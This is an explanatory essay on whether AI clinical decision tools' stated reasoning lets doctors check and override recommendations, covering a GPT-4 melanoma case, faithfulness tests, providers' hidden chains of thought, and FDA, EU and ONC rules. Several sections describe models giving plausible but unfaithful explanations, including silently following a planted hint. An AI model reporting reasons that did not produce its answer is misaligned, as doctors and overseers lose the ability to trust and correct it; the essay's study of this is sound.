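# Whether an AI system's stated reasoning lets doctors check and correct its recommendations

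## What an AI system shows a doctor, and what it would mean to check it

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a drug dose or an estimate of risk. Many newer systems run on large language models, which can write out reasons as easily as a diagnosis. The advice is the system's recommendation, and the text it displays as grounds for that advice is its stated reasoning. Companies that offer these systems leave the final check to the doctor. In its help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, OpenAI tells users of that chatbot, which is free to verified clinicians in the United States, that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should verify information themselves.

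A case from a 2026 trial illustrates what a doctor might have to check. A 59-year-old woman came to an emergency department after four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. An MRI showed a mass in the eye socket. Other scans showed many masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes in the chest and abdomen, and abnormally dense bone in the vertebrae. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and to get tissue for a diagnosis. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented middle layer of the eye.

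Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, took the case from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave it to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with three different prompts. The prompt "Diagnose the patient" produced the most basic answer, a few sentences that repeat the findings and conclude that she has metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye, "possibly from a choroidal melanoma". The choroid is part of the uvea, so this is correct, though tentative. In the trial, this format counts as a diagnosis without an explanation, although the answer includes some brief reasons.

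Asked to list and explain possible diagnoses, the AI system ranked five: metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis. It gave a sentence or two for or against each, but did not list melanoma. Under carcinoma, it said the eye mass could be a metastasis, meaning the cancer would have spread to the eye rather than from it.

The third prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation. The output starts with the diagnosis, metastatic ocular melanoma. It discusses the symptoms, the scans, the spread, the history of the eye and its removal under separate headings, then repeats the diagnosis.

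The trial measured whether the format of the explanation affected how often radiologists were right, and the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes uncorrected. Asking for a different kind of explanation had also changed GPT-4's recommendation, so the three formats did not all explain the same answer.

### Other forms of explanation

A system that reads scans may lay a heat map over the image, colouring the regions that most affected its output, but the doctor has to work out what the colours mean. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) separates evidence from interpretation because evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it. A bright patch over the left lung could mean that the system picked up a tumour or that it picked up a chest drain.

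Systems that predict risk from laboratory values and vital signs often list feature weights, which show how much each input pushed the prediction up or down. Two common methods for calculating them are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single patient. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to credit each input with its average effect on the prediction over every order in which the inputs could be added. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods show which inputs mattered most but not what associations the model has learned. For example, a doctor might learn that age raised a risk estimate without learning what age was a proxy for.

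Some systems retrieve past cases with scans or records similar to the current patient's and show how those cases turned out. Others cite sources. ChatGPT for Clinicians selects the sources it uses and gives the title, journal, authors and date of each. A doctor can open a cited article to see whether it supports the claim, but would still have to judge whether the claim applies to this patient.

The oldest form of explanation is a score simple enough to read. CURB-65, for patients with pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and being 65 or older. A doctor can redo the sum by hand, and the explanation can't misdescribe how the score was produced because the sum is the whole calculation.

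### Where the text on the screen comes from

Language models mostly explain their answers in prose, and two explanations that look alike can be produced in different ways. A model generates text one fragment at a time, using all the text so far as input for the next fragment. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, but it isn't guaranteed to.

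GPT-4 named the melanoma in the first sentence of its step-by-step output. The paragraphs after it could not have influenced that answer, so they are a justification of it, though they may still describe factors that did influence it. Spitzer and colleagues call this format "chain-of-thought" and describe it as showing how the model arrives at its recommendation, but the order of the text does not support that description.

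A separate model can also write the justification. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes systems in which a "generator", trained on example explanations, produces text about a decision that another component has made. For example, a hospital could pair an image classifier that outputs only "malignant, 87%" with a language model that writes a paragraph justifying that result. The paragraph might be sound radiology even though the language model had no part in the classifier's decision.

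Current models from the big companies reason at length before they reply, and the companies hide that reasoning. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, says that no setting gives access to the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and the reasoning model never receives it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default, and a user who tries to get the model to include its internal reasoning in the reply may get a refusal.

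OpenAI does much the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. It doesn't show the raw reasoning, and it provides a summary only if the developer asks for one. Google's models generate full thoughts and output a summary of them, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. The labels can be misleading. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says at the top that console users can view "the full thinking process", but further down it describes the contents of the same "Thoughts" panel as a summary.

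Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the main exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss returns its raw chain of thought, but the company's hosted models will not do so "for the time being", according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) point out in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* that this means the provider decides which text a clinician can read.

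All of these are settings for developers, and a doctor sees only what the hospital's software passes on. Often that will be just the reply, a recommendation with some reasons, which the model wrote after its hidden reasoning. Those reasons may closely match the hidden reasoning, but a doctor who sees only the reply can't check whether they do.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their second 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, adds that plausibility does not depend on the model being right.

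Suppose the woman with the eye mass had arrived with a referral letter containing another doctor's guess at the diagnosis. The table lists four things that could then have happened inside a model. They are invented, because nobody knows what produced GPT-4's answer in the real case.

| | The stated reasoning is faithful | The stated reasoning is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right (melanoma)** | The eye mass, the blindness and the liver masses led to the answer, and the text cites them. | The letter's guess, "melanoma", led to the answer. The text cites the eye mass, the blindness and the liver masses. |
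| **The recommendation is wrong (carcinoma)** | The liver and bone findings led to the answer and the blindness carried no weight. The text shows this, so a doctor can object. | The letter's guess, "carcinoma", led to the answer. The text cites the liver and bone findings. |

All four texts could be fluent and medically plausible. If the letter determined the system's answer, the doctor reads an argument that looks sound whether the guess was good or bad, and learns nothing about the letter's influence. Afolabi and colleagues worry that spurious reasoning behind a correct answer can erode clinicians' trust, and that a persuasive rationale for a wrong answer can lead to harm. Jacovi and Goldberg make a similar point about a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation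 may be the worst case in that setting.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how companies train the models. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can tell whether an explanation reads well, but they can't see the computation behind it. The paper says this training may conflict with faithfulness, and that most evaluations of such explanations assess plausibility.

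Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers instead use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary across tasks and models, and how to validate the tests remains an open problem.

### What a doctor might be checking

Checking an AI system's reasoning can mean several things, the simplest of which is comparing the stated facts with the patient's record. GPT-4's step-by-step text mostly passes this check. However, one section is headed "Pathological Confirmation" but reports only that surgeons removed the eye and obtained tissue. The case description contains no laboratory result, yet a hurried reader could think that a pathologist had confirmed the melanoma.

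A doctor also has to judge whether the conclusion follows from the facts. The ranked list does badly here. It accurately repeats the findings on the liver, lymph nodes and spine, but it doesn't account for several years of blindness in the eye that now has a mass, which is a reason to suspect that the disease began there. To catch this, a doctor has to notice the omission and know enough about eye cancers to see why it matters.

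The doctor can't learn from either job whether the stated reasons produced the recommendation, however carefully they read. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can be graded correct and complete even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer, so testing faithfulness requires a separate experiment.

The usual experiment is an ablation test. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a model answers a clinical question and lists five concepts as the most important to its answer. The researchers then delete the explicit mention of one concept from the question, ask again, and repeat this for the other four. A concept counts as causal if deleting it changes the answer. The score is the share of cited concepts that are causal, so if two of the five deletions change the answer, the score is 0.4. In a hint test, researchers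 instead add a suggested answer to the prompt and check whether the model follows it and whether its explanation mentions it.

According to the paper, the ablation score measures how sensitive the output is to deleting a phrase, but does not prove an internal mechanism. Deleting a phrase can make the case description incoherent, or the model may fill the gap from what it learned in training. A finding can also look irrelevant when it is only redundant. For example, if the liver masses are deleted, the eye mass and the blindness might still be enough for the model to diagnose melanoma.

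A doctor with a chatbot could try a rough ablation test by deleting a finding and asking again. But answers vary somewhat from run to run, so one changed answer may be due to chance. Getting the same explanation several times can't replace the test, because a model can consistently repeat an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* therefore measures stability separately, by asking each question ten times and comparing the wording of the explanations.

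A sound argument for melanoma supports the diagnosis whatever went on inside the model. A doctor who can judge the whole argument, including what it leaves out, may therefore not need to know what produced the recommendation for the patient at hand. If she doesn't know enough to judge it, she is trusting the system, and then it matters a good deal whether the text describes how the system reached its recommendation or only how a good doctor would have argued for it.

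### Following and overriding

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. An AI system's stated reasoning could reduce this bias by giving the doctor something to test, or worsen it if a convincing explanation makes the doctor feel that someone has already checked the advice.

Researchers study this by counting how often doctors and systems agree. Spitzer and colleagues define adherence as the share of cases in which the doctor's diagnosis matches the system's, and overriding as the share in which it doesn't. For the ranked list, they count a match with the top entry as adherence. Neither measure shows why a doctor agreed or disagreed. A radiologist who agrees with the system's diagnosis of melanoma counts as adhering even if they would have made the same diagnosis unaided. A radiologist who replaces the system's wrong diagnosis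 with another wrong one counts as overriding. A control group without the system helps because it shows how often doctors make the same errors on their own.

An overall adherence figure also doesn't show whether doctors follow a system when it is right and override it when it is wrong. If a system is right in 16 of 20 cases, a doctor who follows it in those 16 and overrides it in the other four has an adherence of 80% and could get all 20 right. A doctor who follows it in all four wrong cases and overrides it in four of the right ones also has an adherence of 80%, but gets only 12 right.

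## What transparency frameworks and laws give clinicians in practice

A doctor needs information that distinguishes the 16 right recommendations from the four wrong ones to know which to override. Researchers and lawmakers have written several lists of what an AI system should supply. The lists mix facts about the system, such as which hospitals its training data came from, with facts about the individual patient, such as which blood test raised the risk estimate.

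### Two published frameworks

*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) sets out what developers should build and test before clinicians evaluate a system. Most of its examples are models that predict risk in intensive care. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) describes a system that answers a doctor's question from a library of guidelines and studies, cites its sources, and logs what it did.

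| Framework | About the patient at hand | About the system in general |
|---|---|---|
| Bakumenko and colleagues | Which inputs, which stretch of time and which type of data drove the prediction; how uncertain the prediction is | How the system combines its data; how and on whom the developers trained it; which inputs matter across all patients; whether its risk estimates match real outcomes; how it copes with missing data and different groups of patients |
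| Alu and Oluwadare | The recommendation; a warning if confidence is low; a log of the question, the patient data and the reasoning steps | The guideline or study cited and the strength of its evidence; a warning if the research left out some groups; a history of changes to the library |

Suppose a model estimates that an intensive care patient has a high risk of death. Under the first framework, the doctor would see which measurements raised the estimate. The explanation should also show the time period that affected it, because a six-hour decline on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores consciousness, means something different from a single low score. If the model uses both clinical notes and vital signs, it should report how much each contributed, so the doctor can look at the phrases or measurements in whichever contributed more.

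The uncertainty estimate should distinguish between patients who are hard for anyone to predict from the available data and patients who are unlike those the model learned from. For the second group, Bakumenko and colleagues think the model should sometimes decline to give a prediction.

An overall measure of calibration, the match between predicted risks and real outcomes, can be misleading about one patient. Suppose a model gives 80 patients a 10% risk and 20 patients a 60% risk, and eight people in each group fall ill. The estimate is exactly right for the larger group but 20 percentage points too high for the smaller one. A common summary, the expected calibration error, weights each group's gap by its share of patients, so here it is only 4 percentage points. A doctor treating someone from the smaller group would need to know about the 20-point error.

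In their framework, Bakumenko and colleagues ask for faithful explanations. Developers should run a kind of ablation test on the inputs marked as important in an explanation, and should check whether the explanation changes when they alter the model's parameters or training data. If a heat map looks the same after the model has been scrambled, it gives the doctor little information about the model. But the framework sets no pass mark and includes these tests only "where feasible". A good average result also wouldn't guarantee that the explanation for any one patient is faithful.

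The framework's developers did not test it with clinicians. They write that only user studies can show whether an explanation is usable and useful, and they chose the name "Transparent Design" to avoid claiming explainability.

Alu and Oluwadare illustrate their design with an invented emergency. A doctor asks for the fluid protocol for a patient with suspected sepsis and low blood pressure. The system finds a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg in the record, translates "low blood pressure" into the standard term "hypotension", and retrieves the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guideline. The doctor then sees an instruction to give 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight immediately, along with the guideline's recommendation number, a link to the text and a grade (strong recommendation, low quality of evidence).

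The grade is useful, and the doctor can quickly check that the guideline recommends this volume. But the displayed text mentions nothing about the patient except the suspected sepsis, not even the blood pressure the system looked up. If the patient also has heart failure, which can make that much fluid dangerous, the doctor can't tell from this screen whether the system took it into account. The design lets users expand the answer to see a detailed rationale, but a doctor treating sepsis may not have time to read it.

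The log contains most of the detail. Each entry records the time, user, question, documents retrieved, reasoning steps and patient data consulted. The patient data is stored as hashes, short codes that show whether someone has altered a record but can't be turned back into the record. An investigator could use the log and the original patient record to reconstruct a bad recommendation weeks later.

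The log would be less complete than Alu and Oluwadare suggest. They want it to capture the exact steps the reasoning engine took. A hospital that used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could log only a summary of the reasoning, and even a full chain of thought might not show what determined the answer. Their design also includes a "critic", a second AI agent that checks whether the cited passage supports the recommendation. It could catch a misattributed citation but could not detect when a correct citation had no influence on the answer.

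The two frameworks treat numerical scores differently. Alu and Oluwadare keep complicated probability scores off the screen because the scores could confuse or overwhelm clinicians. Bakumenko and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. Testing could settle the question, but nobody has built the source-verified system yet. Its designers plan a study in which 50 to 60 clinicians would work through cases without AI, with an ordinary tool that cites sources, and with the new system. They would measure speed, usability, mental workload and trust, and a later phase would assess decision quality.

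### The US exemption for advice that a doctor can review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that is meant to help diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 took some clinical decision support out of that category. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
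2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA lists the current version, dated 29 January 2026, as final. It isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways.

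In the case of the woman with the eye mass, software that analysed her MRI would be a device however well it explained itself. Software that read the radiologist's written report could fall outside the device rules, because the FDA treats a report as medical information. GPT-4's ranked list of five diagnoses left out the correct one, but the agency accepts that format under the third criterion. A single definite diagnosis normally fails that criterion, though since January 2026 the agency has said it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

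For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the inputs and their quality requirements. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, with enough detail about the data for a doctor to judge whether the data represent her patients. In addition to this information about the system, the output should state what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. The agency thinks showing how the software applied its logic to that patient also helps.

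One of the agency's examples of exempt software is a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The program names the practice guidelines it uses, describes how the patient's data match their criteria, and indicates if an expected input was missing. A doctor could go through the guidelines and either reach the same list or find out why theirs differs.

In another example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA concludes that this software is a device because the doctor can't independently review the basis for its recommendations. The developer states the software's purpose and intended patients, and the doctor has time to think. But the software doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, gives too little detail about its training and validation data, and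 doesn't help the doctor understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

The word "influenced" is the closest the guidance comes to calling for faithful reasons. Read literally, it means that a list of variables that played no part in the recommendation would not be enough. But the guidance describes no way to check whether the listed variables had an influence. The only testing it suggests specifically for this criterion is usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand an explanation but not whether the explanation matches how the model produced its recommendation. The rest of the advice is about readability: using plain language, avoiding information overload, and putting the most relevant information first.

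For software that applies a published guideline step by step, this hardly matters, because the guideline is the basis and the doctor can read it. A language model is harder to fit into the scheme because it could produce a paragraph matching the patient to a guideline, like the one in the kidney example, whether or not the guideline determined its answer. If the developer relies on that paragraph to claim the exemption, the product also avoids FDA review as a device, even if the paragraph doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

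Software that fails the fourth criterion remains subject to FDA oversight as a device but is not banned. A device may give its users less explanation than exempt software does. Alu and Oluwadare cite 2024 FDA principles under which developers of AI devices should tell users about the system's logic and performance, but those principles are also guidance.

The agency distinguishes two forms of automation bias, following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and notes that the bias grows when a decision is urgent. It therefore considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, since a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance dropped most of the language under which software failed the third criterion for urgency alone, and dealt with urgency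 under the fourth instead. The agency lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Software that gave the sepsis answer in Alu and Oluwadare's walkthrough, which tells a doctor to start fluids immediately, would probably be one too, even though the answer includes a citation.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body under EU device law. Alu and Oluwadare expect most clinical AI to be classed as high-risk.

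Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer, here usually a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy and known risks. They must also describe its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A developer whose system doesn't explain individual recommendations can argue that this last requirement doesn't apply.

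Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Alu and Oluwadare claim that linking a recommendation to its source fulfils the oversight requirement. The link would help, but the article requires much more, including a person with the competence and the means to overrule the system.

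Article 86 of the Act also gives the person affected by a decision, but not the doctor, a right to an explanation. A patient can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only uses listed in Annex III, including the triage of emergency patients, and excludes software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A doctor could also answer truthfully without knowing what had produced the software's suggestion, for example by saying that it suggested a diagnosis and she agreed because of the scans.

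None of these articles requires a test of faithfulness. One could argue that "interpret correctly" rules out explanations that misdescribe the system, since a doctor who relies on an invented reason has misinterpreted the output. But a developer could read the phrase as requiring only that doctors understand what a score or label means.

The EU AI Act as adopted applies the high-risk rules to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, a hospital in December 2026 can't yet use Articles 13 and 14 to demand anything from the maker of an AI medical device.

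### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

A different American rule works through the software that holds patients' records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records that is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to some Medicare payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

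Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and intended patients, its risks and limits, its training data, how its developer validated it, its performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

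A model card of this kind is the same for every patient. A doctor could learn from it that the developers trained a sepsis alert mostly on adults, but not why the alert went off for a particular patient. The rule therefore didn't require faithful or readable reasons for individual recommendations, though it did require facts that someone could check, such as a performance figure to compare with the hospital's own results.

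ONC is removing the model card requirements. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposed in December 2025 to "fully remove" them. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It ends the source-attribute duties and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools from 28 December, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The old duties therefore remain in the regulations in early December 2026. ONC kept a requirement that certified software support user feedback on decision support based on published evidence.

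The proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule relied partly on reports from developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information. Developers bear the cost of the rule, so they have an interest in that finding. But it isn't surprising, because a doctor on a ward round has little reason to reopen a document that does not change from one patient to the next.

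Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments on the model cards opposed removing them, and that some argued the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, rather than doctors at the bedside. How often clinicians open a model card is a poor measure of its value to those teams. A hospital can still ask for the same information in its contract, though a small one may have less power to insist on it.

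ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal nondiscrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic replies that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rules. That is a little too pessimistic. A developer who claims the exemption for reviewable advice still has a reason to disclose much of what the model card contained, because the FDA recommends describing the intended patients, the data and the validation results to meet the exemption's fourth criterion. But a recommendation tied to an exemption is weaker than a condition of certification, and the FDA does not review exempt software before a hospital buys it.

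### What clinicians say they want

Bakumenko and colleagues draw on interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues, which included intensive care clinicians. These clinicians wanted to know which variables had led to a prediction so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted models to follow a process similar to the one they already use in evidence-based medicine. One junior clinician said that doctors can still consider a number given without explanation, but they give it less weight than one whose meaning they understand.

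Some clinicians wanted technical detail, and one in intensive care asked for "the equation to know what the weights are". A doctor could have that for CURB-65, but nobody can supply an equation for a language model that a person could use. More of the requests were about using the prediction: how certain it is, what changed in the patient to produce it, and whether it fits the clinical picture. Whether clinicians kept using and trusting a model often depended on its agreement with their own clinical judgement.

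That last finding is a problem if stated reasoning is meant to help doctors catch errors. A doctor who trusts a system when its reasons resemble her own is responding to how plausible they sound. She may reject a correct recommendation because it rests on an unfamiliar pattern, or accept a wrong one because the text follows the argument she would have made. Comparing the system's reasons with her own can still reveal a missing fact, such as the years of blindness in the melanoma case.

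Transparency is also only part of what clinicians ask for. In 2025, Tun and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of trust in AI decision support and found eight themes, which Alu and Oluwadare list. They included system transparency, training for users, fit with the workflow, reliability, validation in different settings, and control by the clinician. A doctor could have good reason to trust a system because it has been accurate in her own hospital, even without seeing a reason for any single recommendation, but whether medicine should settle for that is disputed.

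Clinicians seem to like citations. In a 2025 study by Hurt and colleagues, as described by Alu and Oluwadare, physicians evaluated OpenEvidence, a system that answers medical questions from published sources, and rated its recommendations as clear, relevant and well supported. Users said that references to official guidelines made them more confident. That added confidence is desirable only if it is greater for correct answers than for wrong ones. Ratings can't measure that difference, so testing for it requires experiments that include wrong answers.

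## Three views of how doctors can be protected from wrong recommendations

Researchers disagree about how to protect doctors from wrong recommendations. Some want doctors to read a system's reasons and judge them. Others would rely on testing the system's performance, and think that reasons for individual cases add little or even do harm. Still others want hospitals to use models simple enough for clinicians to read in full and alter. Most papers in this dispute concern models that classify images or predict risks and whose workings nobody can follow. Such models are called "black boxes", and the term also applies to language models.

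### Showing doctors the reasoning

In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) compare AI systems with laboratory tests. Doctors know which chemical reactions a blood test relies on, but they can't explain why one patient's sample gave the result it did. An AI system can often explain both which inputs matter in general and which mattered for a particular patient. Amann and colleagues think the general explanation may be enough for some low-risk uses, but that riskier uses will usually need the individual one as well.

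One benefit expected of stated reasoning is that doctors could use it to settle disagreements with the system. A doctor who sees only a recommendation she disagrees with has to choose between it and her own judgment. If she can also see which findings the system relied on, she can ask whether relying on them makes clinical sense and whether she or the system has missed something.

They concede that this works mostly for systematic errors, such as those made when a patient is unlike the people in the training data. Random errors, such as those from noisy measurements, are much harder to spot and will probably go unnoticed if the doctor happens to agree with them.

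Their example of a systematic error is a model that Mount Sinai hospital used to identify high-risk patients from X-rays. It did very well there but badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the particular machine on which the hospital X-rayed its intensive care patients. An explanation that pointed to traces of the machine instead of the lungs would have exposed the problem. Ideally the developers would see it first, but Amann and colleagues also want clinicians to report suspicious cases to the developers.

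Doctors also have to answer to patients. A patient who learns afterwards that a recommendation came from an opaque system can fairly ask for the reasons, and the doctor would have none to give. The system's training may also reflect priorities that the patient doesn't share. A system trained to maximise survival could recommend a harsh treatment to someone who cares more about avoiding suffering. Amann and colleagues argue that to notice such a mismatch, patient and doctor need to see which factors influenced the recommendation.

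Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems come to surpass doctors in accuracy and reliability, doctors will have a prima facie duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. Doctors would then be obliged to follow advice that they couldn't explain to their patients.

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who favours treatment X when a black-box AI system with a better record than human doctors recommends treatment Y. If she stays with X, she knowingly chooses the option more likely to be wrong. If she switches to Y, she abandons her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity. She might also make up a reason for Y, deceiving both herself and the patient.

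Suppose instead that the system shows that it chose Y partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor looks into this, finds a genetic disposition she had overlooked, and changes her mind. In another case, she might find that the system had made a false association and override it. Either way, she learns something she can use with later patients. Lim and colleagues present this as one reason to prefer transparent systems, to be weighed against any loss of accuracy. They expect it to matter less in emergencies, when stopping to think can delay treatment.

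Spitzer and colleagues apply a similar argument to language models. They think step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists in their trial decide when to follow GPT-4 and when to override it. Because the text follows one line of reasoning to one diagnosis, a doctor who notices an inconsistency can still think of alternatives. A list of five diagnoses can look complete, so doctors may stop looking beyond it. Doctors who did that for the woman with the eye mass would have missed the melanoma.

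### If the reasons are unfaithful

These arguments mostly rest on the assumption that the reasons a system displays are its real reasons. Amann and colleagues define explainability as what allows a person to reconstruct why a system made its prediction. Lim and colleagues count an explanation written by a second model as transparent only if it closely matches how the first model works. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research that found unfaithful explanations, and say these do little to help verify a model's reasoning.

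The best reply is that a doctor can catch a false statement about her patient whatever produced it. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report a small example from a chatbot that interviewed patients before their appointments. The chatbot gave a future date for an operation that one patient had already had. A supervising physician corrected the mistake without needing to know anything about the model's internal processes. A doctor could catch the same mistake in a system's stated reasoning, and might then doubt the recommendation too.

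Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, defend a broader version of this reply. They accept that an explanation produced after the fact may not replicate the system's reasoning, but argue that it can still improve users' working knowledge of the system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

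But an argument can mislead without containing a false statement. Lim and colleagues imagine a doctor who hires a skilled rhetorician to justify all her decisions. He can argue convincingly for almost any conclusion, so his arguments give her patients no reason to trust her more. The same could be true of a language model that writes justifications for another model's recommendations, even if every finding it cites is in the record.

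Lim and colleagues allow that a justification can sometimes be useful even if it doesn't describe how the system reached its answer. They think a faithful explanation of an accurate model has the added merit of revealing a way of reasoning that has a record of reaching correct answers. A separately written argument has no such record. The reply about false statements therefore supports only part of the case for showing reasons. Doctors could still check the facts, but they couldn't expect to find out that a model had been recognising X-ray machines.

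### Relying on tests of performance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against explaining single recommendations in 2021. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they argued that explanation techniques can help people understand a model in general but not one patient's result. Users often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, which also draws on Ghassemi and colleagues, says that clinicians who expect the reasons behind an individual prediction can't get them from current methods.

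A doctor looking at a heat map has to guess what the system picked up in a highlighted region, and may then take the map as confirmation of her guess. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that a 2022 study concluded heat maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Doctors may make this kind of guess even when the stated reason is faithful. Lim and colleagues discuss an invented patient, Hal, for whom a system recommends palliative care rather than chemotherapy partly because he likes badminton. They suggest that his doctor could infer that badminton stands for an active life, and talk to him about what he values. That might be a good conversation, but the explanation doesn't confirm the inference, and the system could equally be using badminton because of a quirk in its training data.

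*Beware explanations from AI in health care*, an article from 2021, adds that an explanation produced after a decision doesn't change what the decision was based on. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues, who wrote the article, say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", because users wrongly think they understand the system better. This could do harm, since *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

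People who take this view would protect patients by judging AI recommendations as medicine already judges drugs, by whether patients get better. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both because patients improved. Convincing explanations, however, have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until trials showed that it did not.

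The philosopher Alex John London, a prominent defender of this position, argues that medical knowledge of causes is often too incomplete to support the explanations that people demand of AI. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate. Those tests should use data from varied settings and compare the system with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing the system as conditions change. This requires much more evidence than a developer's claim that its model scores 95% on a benchmark.

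Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison with drugs. They point out that hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control. A system that advises on individual patients may be more like the machine than the drug. They add that systems can be both tested and explained. Developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before spending years on a trial, and trials have weaknesses, such as unrepresentative patients and results that quickly go out of date. Amann and colleagues agree that medicine often relies on experience without explanation, but think this doesn't justify withholding an explanation when one is available.

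Testing also leaves the doctor with a problem, because she can't tell from a system's overall accuracy which of its recommendations are wrong. But to solve it, explanations must meet a higher standard than their defenders tend to acknowledge.

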